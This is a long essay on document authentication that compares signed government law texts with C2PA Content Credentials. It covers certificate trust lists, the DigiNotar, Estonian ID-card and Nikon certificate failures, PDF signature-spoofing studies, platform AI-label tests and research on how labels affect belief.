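Law publishers never needed proof that survives a paraphrase, because the exact words of a statute are the law. But people who share a chatbot's answer mostly pass on its meaning in their own words. A hash of the original won't match a reworded version, and a watermark remains detectable only to the extent that the original wording survives. The practical remedy is to link the reworded answer to the signed original, so that readers can judge whether the new version is fair.

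### GPO's server for AI assistants

Official law now also reaches readers through AI answers. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* reports that in December 2025 GPO announced a server that lets AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw on its publications. Price (2026) reported in *Research Tools* that the public preview began in January. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI assistants to request data from outside sources while answering.

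Laws change after a model's training ends, but with the server, the assistant can look up the current text. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* explains that the server gives the same response to any model that makes the same request and draws on the same data as the GovInfo website. The preview offers basic search and retrieval. Mark Caudill of GPO told the task force that this approach met a growing demand for data that AI can use and spared GPO from choosing the "best" AI agent.

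Servers of this kind seem to help assistants find the right material. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) report in *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* that they improved AI systems' accuracy in retrieving data by 95 percent. They worked with federal open data in general and did not test GPO's server. After retrieving a law, an assistant also still has to explain it.

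Suppose the act on appeals is a federal law on GovInfo, and a tenant asks an assistant whether the court will allow more time. The assistant requests the act, receives the correct sentence, "The court may extend time", and replies that the court will extend the deadline. The tenants' association made the same mistake when it typed "shall" for "may". GPO's file is authentic and the server worked, but the tenant has been misled about the law.

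GPO's signature can't prevent this because it covers the exact contents of a PDF, and the reply is a new text that another company's system composed. No law makes the reply official, and GPO never saw it. The Congressional Data Coalition notes that GPO can't control how well a model interprets its publications. GPO could sign what its server sends so that the assistant's software could check it on arrival, but that signature wouldn't cover the reply.

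The AI company could sign the reply and list GPO's file as a source, much as an edited photograph's record lists its ingredients. That would show which version of the act the assistant had used, which would help in a dispute, but not whether the reply stated the act correctly. The tenant would gain more from an exact quotation with a link to the signed PDF. Software can compare the quotation with the official text and detect a change from "may" to "shall" before anybody relies on it.

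### Where the comparison with official publishing breaks down

The largest difference is in whom the signature identifies. A gazette is worth consulting because a particular public office issued it. The signer of a Content Credential is usually the company whose camera or program made the record, and the photographer may not be named at all. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains this and lets people add a verified identity.

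C2PA deliberately leaves names out by default. Its assessment of harms warns that governments could use the standard to force journalists to identify themselves, and since version 2.0 the standard assertions have excluded explicit personal information. A photographer who documents police violence under a repressive government may depend on that. The assessment also warns that a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to an earlier record that still contains what the photographer removed, so it advises making these links optional. Law publishers never had to weigh proof against the author's safety. Because C2PA protects anonymous authors, many valid records show which phone took a picture but not whether its owner is honest. The best argument for signing is that it allows the source to be held to account, but this works only for newsrooms and others who add their names.

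Content Credentials also have far more signers than official legal texts do. GPO signs in the name of one official, whom a law librarian can learn to recognize. C2PA says it has more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. No viewer can judge that many, so software has to check signers against a trust list, and whoever compiles the list gains much of the power that a legislature has over a gazette.

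These signers also face more determined opponents. A false statute is fairly easy to expose because courts and lawyers consult official copies, but a fake photograph may have no original to compare it with and can harm its target within hours. Attackers also have much better access to the signing equipment. GPO keeps its key in its own systems, while camera makers sell signing devices to anyone, including people who will take them apart. The Nikon case shows what happens when one of them succeeds.

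Finally, there is too much media on the web for people to check most of it. Staff at a law publisher can look into each file that seems odd, as the Publications Office does, but C2PA is meant to work at the scale of the web. C2PA advises that a person confirm every watermark or fingerprint match. That is sensible for a newspaper checking one important picture, but no company could do it for everything its users post.

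## Who is allowed to sign, and who decides

The trust list in a reader's software stops an impostor from signing a false statute in a state's name. If even one authority on the list issues a forger a certificate in that name, a copy of the act on appeals with "may" changed to "shall" will look as trustworthy as the real one.

GPO is the only publisher that its readers have to recognise, but Adobe decides which certificate authorities its PDF programs accept, under a policy that it writes for the authorities in its document-signing programme. According to Adobe, readers then need no extra software or settings, but this also means that few of them will ever look at the list of accepted authorities.

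In the EU, national authorities keep the lists. A rule in the Dutch government gazette, Staatscourant (2009), required the national regulator to protect its list by either signing it or publishing it on a secure website. The list therefore had to be authenticated too, and a secure website depends on the same kind of certificate that an intruder forged in the Netherlands two years later.

### DigiNotar, 2011

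DigiNotar began in 1998 as a private venture of Dutch notaries and sold certificates for websites, government services and personal signatures. Its personal certificates were "qualified", which means EU law treats a signature made with one as equal to a handwritten signature, without further argument in court (Frantzen, 2011, *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*).

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar. An intruder entered the company's web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1, and made the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed the problem was over. On August 28 somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers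 had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure that they had found them all. The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs stored on them. The software may also have been able to make false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones, so nobody could reliably tell real certificates from false ones, and all of them had to be withdrawn.

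The regulator, OPTA, took the same view of the qualified certificates, although nobody had found a false one. OPTA rejected an objection from DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee in *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), explaining that proof of misuse was unnecessary because the intruder could have misused the server at any moment. One username and a weak password gave access to every certificate server. The trustee pointed out that auditors had never objected to putting all the servers in one Windows domain, and OPTA replied that security could be inadequate even if auditors had not objected.

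OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on September 14 and gave it two weeks to revoke its qualified certificates, which Frantzen estimates numbered about 4,200. Notaries and bailiffs, who needed the certificates to file deeds, sued for more time and lost on September 27.

The land registry held each deed signed with a revoked certificate for 24 hours so that the notary could withdraw it, then registered it with a warning, according to a letter from the justice minister in Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011). To get the warnings removed, notaries printed a daily list of their filings, signed it by hand and posted it to the registry. The minister reported some delay but no serious disruption. The emergency procedure worked because the registry dealt with a known group of professionals whom it could contact every day.

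Older signatures mostly survived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch government revokes DigiNotar's CA root certificates* reports that, according to Adobe, recent versions of its software judged a signature as of the time of signing if the file included validation information from that time. This rule protected genuine documents, but it would equally have protected a forgery signed in July with a false certificate that had not yet been revoked.

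The list keepers moved cautiously. Neowin's *DigiNotar fallout* reports that Adobe delayed removing DigiNotar's qualified authority until September 13 because the Dutch government explicitly asked for time to prepare its systems. Even then, version 10 of Adobe's software could update its list automatically, but version 9 needed new code, according to eWeek's *Adobe Releases 13 Security Patches, Revokes DigiNotar Certs*. Threatpost's *Dutch Government Sets Sept. 28 Kill Date for DigiNotar Certs* (2011) reported that the government defended its own slower timetable as a "controlled transition".

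The *Besluit van 17 september 2013 tot wijziging van het Besluit elektronische handtekeningen* (Staatsblad, 2013) required providers of qualified certificates in the Netherlands to report security breaches. DigiNotar had known about its intruder for almost six weeks before the public found out.

### Estonia's identity cards, 2017

Estonia's certificate authority did its job, but the country's identity cards generated weak keys. Each card has a chip holding a secret key, which residents use to sign contracts and other documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature.

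In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that software from the chip maker Infineon chose its secret primes according to a pattern that made them easier to find. Suppose, for example, that a chip uses only primes that are one more than a multiple of 30, and that the product of its two primes, which is public, is 1,891. The smaller prime can't exceed the square root, about 43, so it must be 31, and dividing gives the other prime, 61. Without knowing the pattern, someone trying the primes in order would need eleven attempts instead of one. The real attack used much more advanced mathematics but exploited the same kind of regularity. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing.

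Estonia's authorities learned of the flaw, which affected about 750,000 cards, on August 30 and announced it on September 5. They closed the public directory of certificates, because an attacker needs the public key to start, and kept the cards working while engineers prepared a different type of key. On the night of November 3 the government suspended the affected certificates. Cardholders who did not update their cards, online or at an office, by the end of March 2018 lost their certificates.

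Nobody has reported a forged signature, and signatures from before the suspension stayed valid. An Estonian signature file normally includes a confirmation, obtained at the time of signing, that the certificate was valid, so an attacker who worked out a key after November 3 could not convincingly backdate a signature. The confirmations would not have exposed someone who secretly broke a key in 2016, because that forger would have received a genuine confirmation.

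### How C2PA admits signers

C2PA made its own trust list instead of using Adobe's or the lists that web browsers use. C2PA says it did this because proving where media came from is a different problem, in which it matters that only trusted parties can issue Content Credentials. The list names certificate authorities, which may give signing certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme.

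C2PA first used an interim trust list. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 review by the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, found that C2PA had not made public the criteria for joining the list or who decided. The review did not assess the conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, but noted that little information about it was public either. C2PA has since published rules for certificate authorities and security requirements for products, which answers much of the criticism. It froze the interim list on January 1, 2026. C2PA still treats content signed under that list as valid, but wants checking software to label it as relying on the older model.

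An applicant now has to get through several steps, which *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, sets out:

1. The company fills in a form and signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. It shows that its product writes records correctly, and submits a document on how the product makes and stores its keys and prevents misuse.
3. C2PA issues a letter confirming that the product conforms.
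4. A certificate authority checks the company's legal existence and the product, and then issues the certificate.

The certificate records which of two assurance levels the product reached. The higher level requires stronger protection, such as keeping the key in secure hardware. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The programme began with companies' self-reports because full audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). DigiNotar failed despite regular audits, so self-reports are a weak filter for a list meant to cover thousands of products.

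The price is harder to determine. C2PA's *FAQs* state that using the standard requires no licence fee or membership, and that each certificate authority sets its own fees. Leo Grove, the chief executive of SSL.com, argues in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that enterprise prices would shut out small teams. SSL.com now offers qualifying products a free basic certificate for one year, with up to 10,000 timestamps. The offer is partly marketing, since the company also sells a premium tier, but it removes one cost. Applicants must still do the legal and technical work. DigiCert (2026), another seller, describes conformance as closer to product certification than to taking part in an open-source project.

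### The Nikon certificates, 2025

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Nine days later it suspended the service. Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture built on an image from another camera.

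PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then used an AI tool to make a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it into Nikon's raw file format, and got his camera to sign it through the same mode. He did this without breaking current cryptography, which C2PA's FAQs claim would be necessary to fake Content Credentials.

Nikon told customers in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service. Suspending it had only stopped new certificates. A camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which would remove the certificate. Checking tools did not look for revocations by default, so they went on accepting the pug. When Horshack forced a tool to look, the picture failed. (The April 2026 security analysis dates the revocation to November,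 but by PetaPixel's account this check already worked in September.)

Earlier signatures fared worse than in the Netherlands or Estonia. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces Nikon's email, which warned that the credentials on existing pictures were no longer valid and could not serve as proof of provenance. Every genuine photograph from those weeks lost its proof along with the pug picture. A reliable date could not restore that proof, because the flaw had been there since the first day and affected what the camera signed, so the date of a signature could not show whether the picture had come through the lens.

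The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a C2PA timestamp lets a checker accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, without an online query, even if the certificate has since been revoked. This is sensible when a certificate has merely expired, but it would also protect false pictures from a device that had been signing them from the start.

### Open access, anonymity and accountability

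The signer is normally the product, so a freelance journalist with an approved phone doesn't have to apply to C2PA. The list can still exclude people who make their own tools and people who depend on those tools. The World Privacy Forum cites an election expert who tested signed media on an observation mission. Because the certificates were not on the list, warnings about an "unknown" origin appeared, and the expert found that these would confuse viewers and cause distrust. The Forum also reports that one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence.

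C2PA rightly argues that a list open to everybody would be useless because forgers could join it too, which is the lesson of DigiNotar. But an unlisted signer is not necessarily a forger, and software can make the difference clear. C2PA's rules already separate a record that is merely "valid" from one that is also "trusted". Its security guidance requires all checkers to recognise its list but allows customised ones to add authorities. A newsroom could therefore accept an election-monitoring group it knows without asking C2PA to admit the group for everybody.

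Naming people is more contentious. The Creator Assertions Working Group's rules for adding a name let a person prove their identity with a government document, a professional credential or a social media account. The World Privacy Forum is uneasy about this link to identity, and points out that C2PA's warning about pressure on journalists applies especially where governments issue certificates to all citizens. The election expert added that even a record without a name may identify a particular phone and, through it, the owner.

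C2PA says that people can choose whether to use the standard, and that naming people belongs in extensions made by communities that understand the risks. This protects a photographer only as far as the phone maker and local law respect that choice. The review notes that C2PA can't force companies to follow its privacy guidance.

The news industry keeps a separate list of verified publishers so that named organisations can be held accountable for what they sign. IPTC, a standards body for the industry, verifies a publisher's identity and then lists the publisher's certificate from an approved authority. Under its November 2026 policy, IPTC accepts five authorities. It refuses certificates that a vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing such a certificate would make all of them verified publishers. A certificate stays on the list after it expires so that readers can still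 check old content.

Certificate authorities must confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction. A newsroom in exile or a blogger without a company would struggle to qualify, and IPTC concedes that its requirements may be restrictive during the early rollout. It would be sensible to let individuals sign through a device without giving a name, but to expect names from organisations that ask the public to rely on their reputation, as law publishers always have.

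### Compared with EU qualified seals

An EU qualified seal comes closest to the way official texts are authenticated. An organisation that wants a seal proves its identity to a provider, which is audited at least every two years. A national regulator supervises the provider and can remove it from the country's trusted list. Courts throughout the EU must presume that sealed data is intact and comes from the named organisation, a presumption that a C2PA certificate does not carry.

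| | GPO's PDFs in Adobe software | EU qualified seal | C2PA certificate | IPTC news list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the list | Adobe | National authorities | C2PA | IPTC |
| Whom the signature identifies | The Superintendent of Documents | An organisation | A product and its maker | A news organisation |
| Who checks the signer | A certificate authority | An audited provider | C2PA, then a certificate authority | IPTC and a certificate authority |

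A seal would not replace a Content Credential. A newspaper could put a qualified seal on the pug picture, and the seal would be correct because it certifies the newspaper rather than the camera. C2PA tries to certify how devices behave, which is more useful to someone looking at a stranger's photograph but much harder to guarantee. A publisher concerned about its reputation could use both.

Legal supervision did not prevent the DigiNotar disaster, and SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* argued that the EU's proposed replacement for its signature rules would not fix the systemic failures behind it. But the law did make DigiNotar's removal orderly. OPTA acted under a statute and gave written reasons, and both the trustee and the notaries could challenge the decision. C2PA relies instead on a private agreement with each participant. C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven steering committee members, including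 Adobe, Google, Sony, OpenAI and TikTok, and several of them make products that the programme admits.

Nikon's certificates were easy to revoke because the service was days old and had few users. The Dutch record predicts much more hesitation over revoking a popular phone's certificates, since that could discredit millions of authentic pictures and the phone's maker might have a seat on the committee. OPTA refused to wait for the notaries, but C2PA has not yet had to make a comparable decision against one of its largest members.

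## Whether the proof reaches the reader

A trust list helps readers only if the signature survives copying, a program checks the signature on their copy against the list and displays the result, and they understand what the result means. GPO has signed PDFs since 2007, and its instructions describe several ways a reader can end up without a working signature.

### An eagle without a signature

Many browsers open PDFs themselves instead of passing them to Adobe's software, and GPO warns that the signature may then not be checked. The reader sees the text of the act and the picture of the eagle, but may never learn that the check didn't happen. GPO advises readers to set their browsers to open PDFs in Adobe's program, and the steps differ from browser to browser. It gave this advice in January 2019 and again, in nearly the same words, at the end of 2020.

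When a lawyer copies text from a signed PDF into a brief, the signature is not copied with it. A printout of the PDF shows the eagle but not the blue ribbon that marks a successful check, so, like the highlighted copies described earlier, it keeps the picture without the proof. A forger can therefore change "may" to "shall" in the act on appeals, add an eagle, and produce a printout that looks just like a genuine one, although a reader with doubts can download a fresh copy from GovInfo.

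The publishers' figures don't show how often readers check official texts. GPO (2025) counted 1.97 billion retrievals from GovInfo in fiscal year 2025, 16 percent more than the year before, including 489 million of court opinions. The announcement doesn't include a count of signature checks, which GPO would struggle to make because Adobe's program checks signatures on the reader's own computer. The Publications Office of the EU could count checks more easily, because readers upload their files to CheckLex, but it gives no usage figures on the service's page. Checks are probably a tiny fraction of downloads, since there is little sign that ordinary readers ever asked for authentication.

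### PDF viewers that approved false documents

Readers who do open the file in the right program rely on that program to check the signature properly. In *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*, Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019) tested 22 desktop PDF viewers and got 21 of them, including Adobe's, to display altered content while reporting a valid signature. They also fooled six of eight online services that check signatures. The attacks required only a signed PDF, such as an Amazon invoice, and not the signer's key.

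The cryptography worked. The weakness was that content can be added to a PDF after someone signs it, which is useful when a second person has to sign a contract or add a note. PDF viewing software has to determine which additions are harmless, but there was no standard procedure for this, and each software company had written its own. Mladenov and colleagues reported the flaws to the companies and helped fix them.

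*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) tested 29 viewers after the companies had responded to the earlier study with repairs, and found 16 vulnerable to an attacker who hides content in a document before somebody else signs it. This is a danger for contracts, which one party often drafts and another signs. It is less of a danger for a law publisher that makes its own PDFs, although a dishonest employee could still try it.

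A third study, *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021), examined certified PDFs, which are signed files whose publisher decides which later changes to permit. It named GPO and the legislature of British Columbia as users. Of the 26 applications tested, 24 were vulnerable to at least one attack. Whether any of these attacks would have worked on a federal law depends on which changes GPO permits in its files, so the result is not evidence that anyone could have forged one. Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice had issued patches by early 2021.

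PDF signatures were introduced in 1999, and readers relied on them for twenty years before anyone thoroughly tested the viewers that check them. This record predicts that C2PA's weak point will also be the checking software. The April 2026 analysis, in which certified checkers gave contradictory results for the same file, fits that prediction well. That analysis came four years after the first version of the C2PA specification, much sooner than the equivalent tests of PDF viewers.

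### What platforms keep and show

C2PA has an official checking page much like CheckLex. According to *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025), the viewer has to supply the file or a link to it, and the check then runs on the viewer's own device. A fact-checker will do this, but somebody scrolling through hundreds of videos won't, so in practice the platform has to read the record and display the result.

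In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials to everything it produces, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it was AI-generated, and, according to the summary in *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025), it put the notice where few people would see it. One video is a small test, but larger ones followed. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025 and repeated the test in March 2026. Then, for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded the output of ten AI tools to four platforms and looked for labels a day later.

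| Test | Uploads | Labelled as AI | Results by platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 169 (33%) | Pinterest was best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 | No total given | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 | 36 (61%) | Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

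The rates seem to be rising, though the tests used different tools and platforms, and the last one was small and used a single new account. Instagram's jump from 14 to 82 percent in six months probably reflects both real improvement and differences in method.

A missing label can be the fault of the AI tool or of the platform. In March, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee, leaving other platforms no C2PA record to read. The September test can separate the two causes because Rijsbosch and colleagues checked each file before uploading it. Eleven of their 17 files carried Content Credentials that passed the official checker. Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads of those files, compared with 8 of the 21 uploads of the others. So the signed records do help, but platforms still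 failed to label about a quarter of the uploads that had a valid one. Instagram labelled all eleven files. TikTok, which says it reads C2PA records, did not label either of the two files from OpenAI.

Coverage also changes from month to month. IPTC (2026) noted with approval that in Indicator's March test YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. In September YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues gave it.

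A platform can label an upload without preserving the proof. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detection tools look for, which include watermarks. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label back into the file. Someone who saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another will therefore usually pass on a copy without its signed record. All of these tests used AI-generated files, so they don't measure how often a news photographer's credential survives, but there is little reason to expect platforms to preserve it more often.

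When a platform strips the record and shows a label, the viewer has no proof to check and must trust the platform, much as readers of Texas session laws trust the archivists. Labels on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube can name the signal behind them, such as an industry-standard AI marker. But viewers may not see the label. In the labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 60 percent of the labels on Instagram and 82 percent on YouTube were visible without opening the description, as were all of those on TikTok and X. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

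Test uploads come from cooperative people who leave the signals in place, so they show platforms at their best. To see what happens in ordinary use, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts and had experts examine 500, of which 400 came from searches on subjects such as war, floods and elections. Among those 400, the experts found 43 deepfakes, meaning fabricated or manipulated scenes that a viewer could take for real. Only 14 of the 43 carried a platform label. The true number of deepfakes was probably higher, because the experts counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication, and five posts they had not classed as artificial carried an AI label. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

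C2PA reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion pieces of content. This figure doesn't show coverage, since nobody outside TikTok knows how many pieces it should have labelled.

### How labels change what people believe

If the label does appear, a viewer still has to work out that "AI-generated" describes how the picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU social media posts that combined human-made or AI-generated images with true or false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Participants judged whether each claim was true.

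Labels helped a little with false claims that came with AI images, the case lawmakers worry about most. People rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent of the time when it did not. But people who saw labels were also less willing to believe true claims that came with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims that came with real photographs. For example, someone might post an old photograph of a flooded city hall with a caption saying the flood happened this morning. The photograph gets no AI label because it is real, and some viewers apparently take the missing label as evidence for the caption.

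To measure the overall effect, the researchers used a statistic called sensitivity. It compares how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones, after converting both rates to standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{true claims accepted}) - z(\text{false claims accepted})$$

Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0, and someone who accepts 50 percent of true claims and 31 percent of false ones scores about 0.5. The group without labels averaged 0.47 and the groups with labels averaged 0.41, so the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it casts doubt on the idea that labels make people think harder, which would have raised the score.

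Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, got a more encouraging result. Their 877 German participants each saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs, and rated whether the event shown had happened. In the groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images had one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. A label reading "Misleading" worked no better than one reading "AI-generated".

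Unlabelled images gained 0.019 on the same scale, about a fifth as much as labelled ones lost. Genuine photographs gained 0.024, while unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, which was not statistically significant, so most of the gain was not the undeserved trust that critics of labelling predict. Taking those estimates at face value, each participant's three labelled fakes lost about 0.27 points of belief in total and the three unlabelled fakes gained about 0.03. The losses would still outweigh the gains if platforms labelled only a third of deepfakes, as in the September sample. But the study was too small to show much about the difference between genuine and AI images. In two larger experiments with 11,044 people in total, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

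The two smaller experiments differ on whether labels help, mainly because they showed people different kinds of images. In the German study, every AI image depicted something false and every photograph something real, so the "AI-generated" label showed exactly which images were false. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, the label was not a reliable sign of falsehood, as is often the case in the real world, and people who relied on it made mistakes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' design will become the more realistic of the two as honest publishers increasingly illustrate true stories with AI images.

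Labels on text have similar effects on credibility and smaller ones on opinion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British survey of 3,861 people, found that an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an argument about a public policy. It changed their opinions about equally whether it was labeled as the work of an AI model, labeled as the work of a human expert, or not labeled. The finding that should worry publishers most comes from Lin and Zhang, who showed 433 people short science texts and found that disclosing AI authorship made correct information less credible.

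A wrong label can also harm genuine items. In the third group of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, some human-made images carried an AI label, and people still relied on labels. There were too few mislabelled photographs to show a clear effect. But if a label lowers belief in an image by 0.27 standard deviations, it would presumably lower belief in a real photograph by a similar amount. The photograph's maker often has little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered an appeal when they mistook human work for AI. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels that its own detection system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

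Lawyers who took the eagle seal as a sign of correctness were nearly right, because a statute creates the rule it states. The same inference fails when a reader takes an AI label as a judgment of whether a claim is true.

### "No credential, so suspect"

Some people would mark real media instead of synthetic media. *Dream machine* (2026) sets out the argument of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that platforms cannot succeed in labelling everything synthetic, because there is too much of it and detection is unreliable. He says they should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media". On this view, if cameras sign genuine pictures, viewers can be suspicious of the rest.

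This depends on how many genuine pictures reach the viewer with a credential on display. Most upload paths strip them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, as do screenshots. Suppose that a platform carries 1,000 realistic pictures, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fakes. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the reasoning works:

1. Cameras sign 30 percent of the genuine pictures, which makes 270.
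2. The credential survives uploading in 20 percent of those, which leaves 54.
3. The platform displays half of the surviving credentials, which leaves 27.
4. No fake carries a credential, which is generous after the Nikon affair.

A viewer who distrusts every picture without a credential now distrusts 973 pictures, of which 100 are fake and 873 are genuine. The chance that any one of them is fake is 100 in 973, or 10.3 percent. Before looking for a credential it was 10 percent, so the missing credential has told the viewer almost nothing. In general, if $f$ is the share of fakes and $s$ is the share of genuine pictures that show a credential:

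$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{no credential}) = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-s)}$$

Changing the assumptions shows where improvement would have to come from. The share of fakes stays at 10 percent throughout.

| Assumed conditions | Genuine pictures that show a credential | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 30% signed, 20% survive, 50% displayed | 27 of 900 | 10.3% |
| Every camera signs, nothing else changes | 90 of 900 | 11.0% |
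| 30% signed, platforms keep and show them all | 270 of 900 | 13.7% |
| 95% signed, 95% survive, 95% displayed | 772 of 900 | 43.9% |
| 99% signed, 99% survive, 99% displayed | 873 of 900 | 78.7% |

Even if every camera signed its pictures, a missing credential would barely improve as evidence of a fake while platforms kept discarding the records. With a 95 percent success rate in signing, survival and display, a picture without a credential would still be more likely genuine than fake. Mosseri's idea remains useful in the other direction, since a valid credential is good evidence for the few pictures that show one. Suspicion of the rest would fall on people with older phones, on anyone whose picture passed through a messaging app, and on photographers who remove the record for their own safety.

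The opposite inference, that a picture without an AI label is real, is also weak. Rijsbosch and colleagues had experts examine 400 posts on risky subjects, and 43 of them, or 11 percent, were deepfakes. Excluding the 14 deepfakes that had labels leaves 29 among 386 posts, or 7.5 percent. (Some of the posts that weren't deepfakes will have had labels too, but excluding them changes the result only slightly.) So a missing label lowers the chance of a deepfake by about three percentage points. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also concludes that, on platforms generally, the absence of a label is not enough to infer the absence of AI.

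Where signing is voluntary, a missing signature counts against a file only if its issuer signs everything and the file came by a route that preserves signatures. An unsigned PDF presented as a direct download from GovInfo deserves suspicion, but a copy of the same act emailed by a colleague may have lost its signature when the colleague highlighted a paragraph. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that most certificates exchanged as PDFs are unsigned. For issuers that don't sign, it proposes comparing a doubtful file with genuine files from the same issuer to see whether it has their usual technical traits.

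Software could reflect this in the messages it shows. The warning "Unknown origin", which troubled the election observers' expert, can lead viewers to suspect an honest picture. If a picture under a news agency's name lacks a record, a more useful message would be that the agency signs all its pictures and this copy has no signature, with a link to the agency's own version. For a stranger's photograph from a platform that strips records, the software should show no warning.

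## Corrected laws and updated models: proving which version is meant

A reader can have the wrong text even when their software checks its signature correctly and displays the result. Suppose the legislature amends the act on appeals, changing "The court may extend time" to "The court shall extend time". A lawyer's old PDF still passes the check because the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. The new PDF passes too, so the check doesn't show the lawyer which version is in force.

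The lawyer can look up the date an amendment took effect. Identifying the right version is harder when a publisher replaces a text under the same name without announcing it. If the publisher signed both files, both are authentic, and two careful readers can quote different words from what they believe is the same document.

### Quiet edits at the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court revised its opinions this way for more than a century. Lazarus (2014), in *The (Non)Finality of Supreme Court Opinions*, explains that an opinion has legal effect from the day the justices announce it, but that only the bound volumes of the *United States Reports* contain the final, official text. The volume with the last decisions of June 2008 came out five years later. Until then, circulating copies carried a notice that the opinion was "subject to formal revision" and a request to report typographical or "other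 formal errors". The Court rarely disclosed what it had changed.

Some changes went well beyond typography. In 1987 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, sent a letter asking it to reword a passage in a water pollution case because the passage had settled a question that lower courts still disagreed about. The Court made the change, and the parties got no notice of the request. Lazarus knew about it because he had drafted the letter.

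In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), which struck down a Texas law against gay sex, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor originally wrote that the dissent "apparently" conceded a point about equal protection, but the official version of the opinion does not contain that sentence. A federal appeals judge endorsed the sentence the next year, and a constitutional law textbook was still printing it in 2012.

On April 29, 2014, Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in an air pollution case attributed to the Environmental Protection Agency an argument that the agency had opposed in an earlier case. Lazarus reported the mistake within hours, and the Court posted a corrected file the next morning. Nothing in the new file showed that it was a revision, so a reader with both files could not tell from them which was correct. Signing the files would not have helped, because both came from the Court and nobody had tampered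 with either.

Lazarus chose these cases because they are striking. He considers the full extent of the practice unknowable, since finding a change meant comparing an early copy with the final one. Most revisions may well have fixed spelling and citations, but lawyers had no practical way to find out which opinions contained the important changes.

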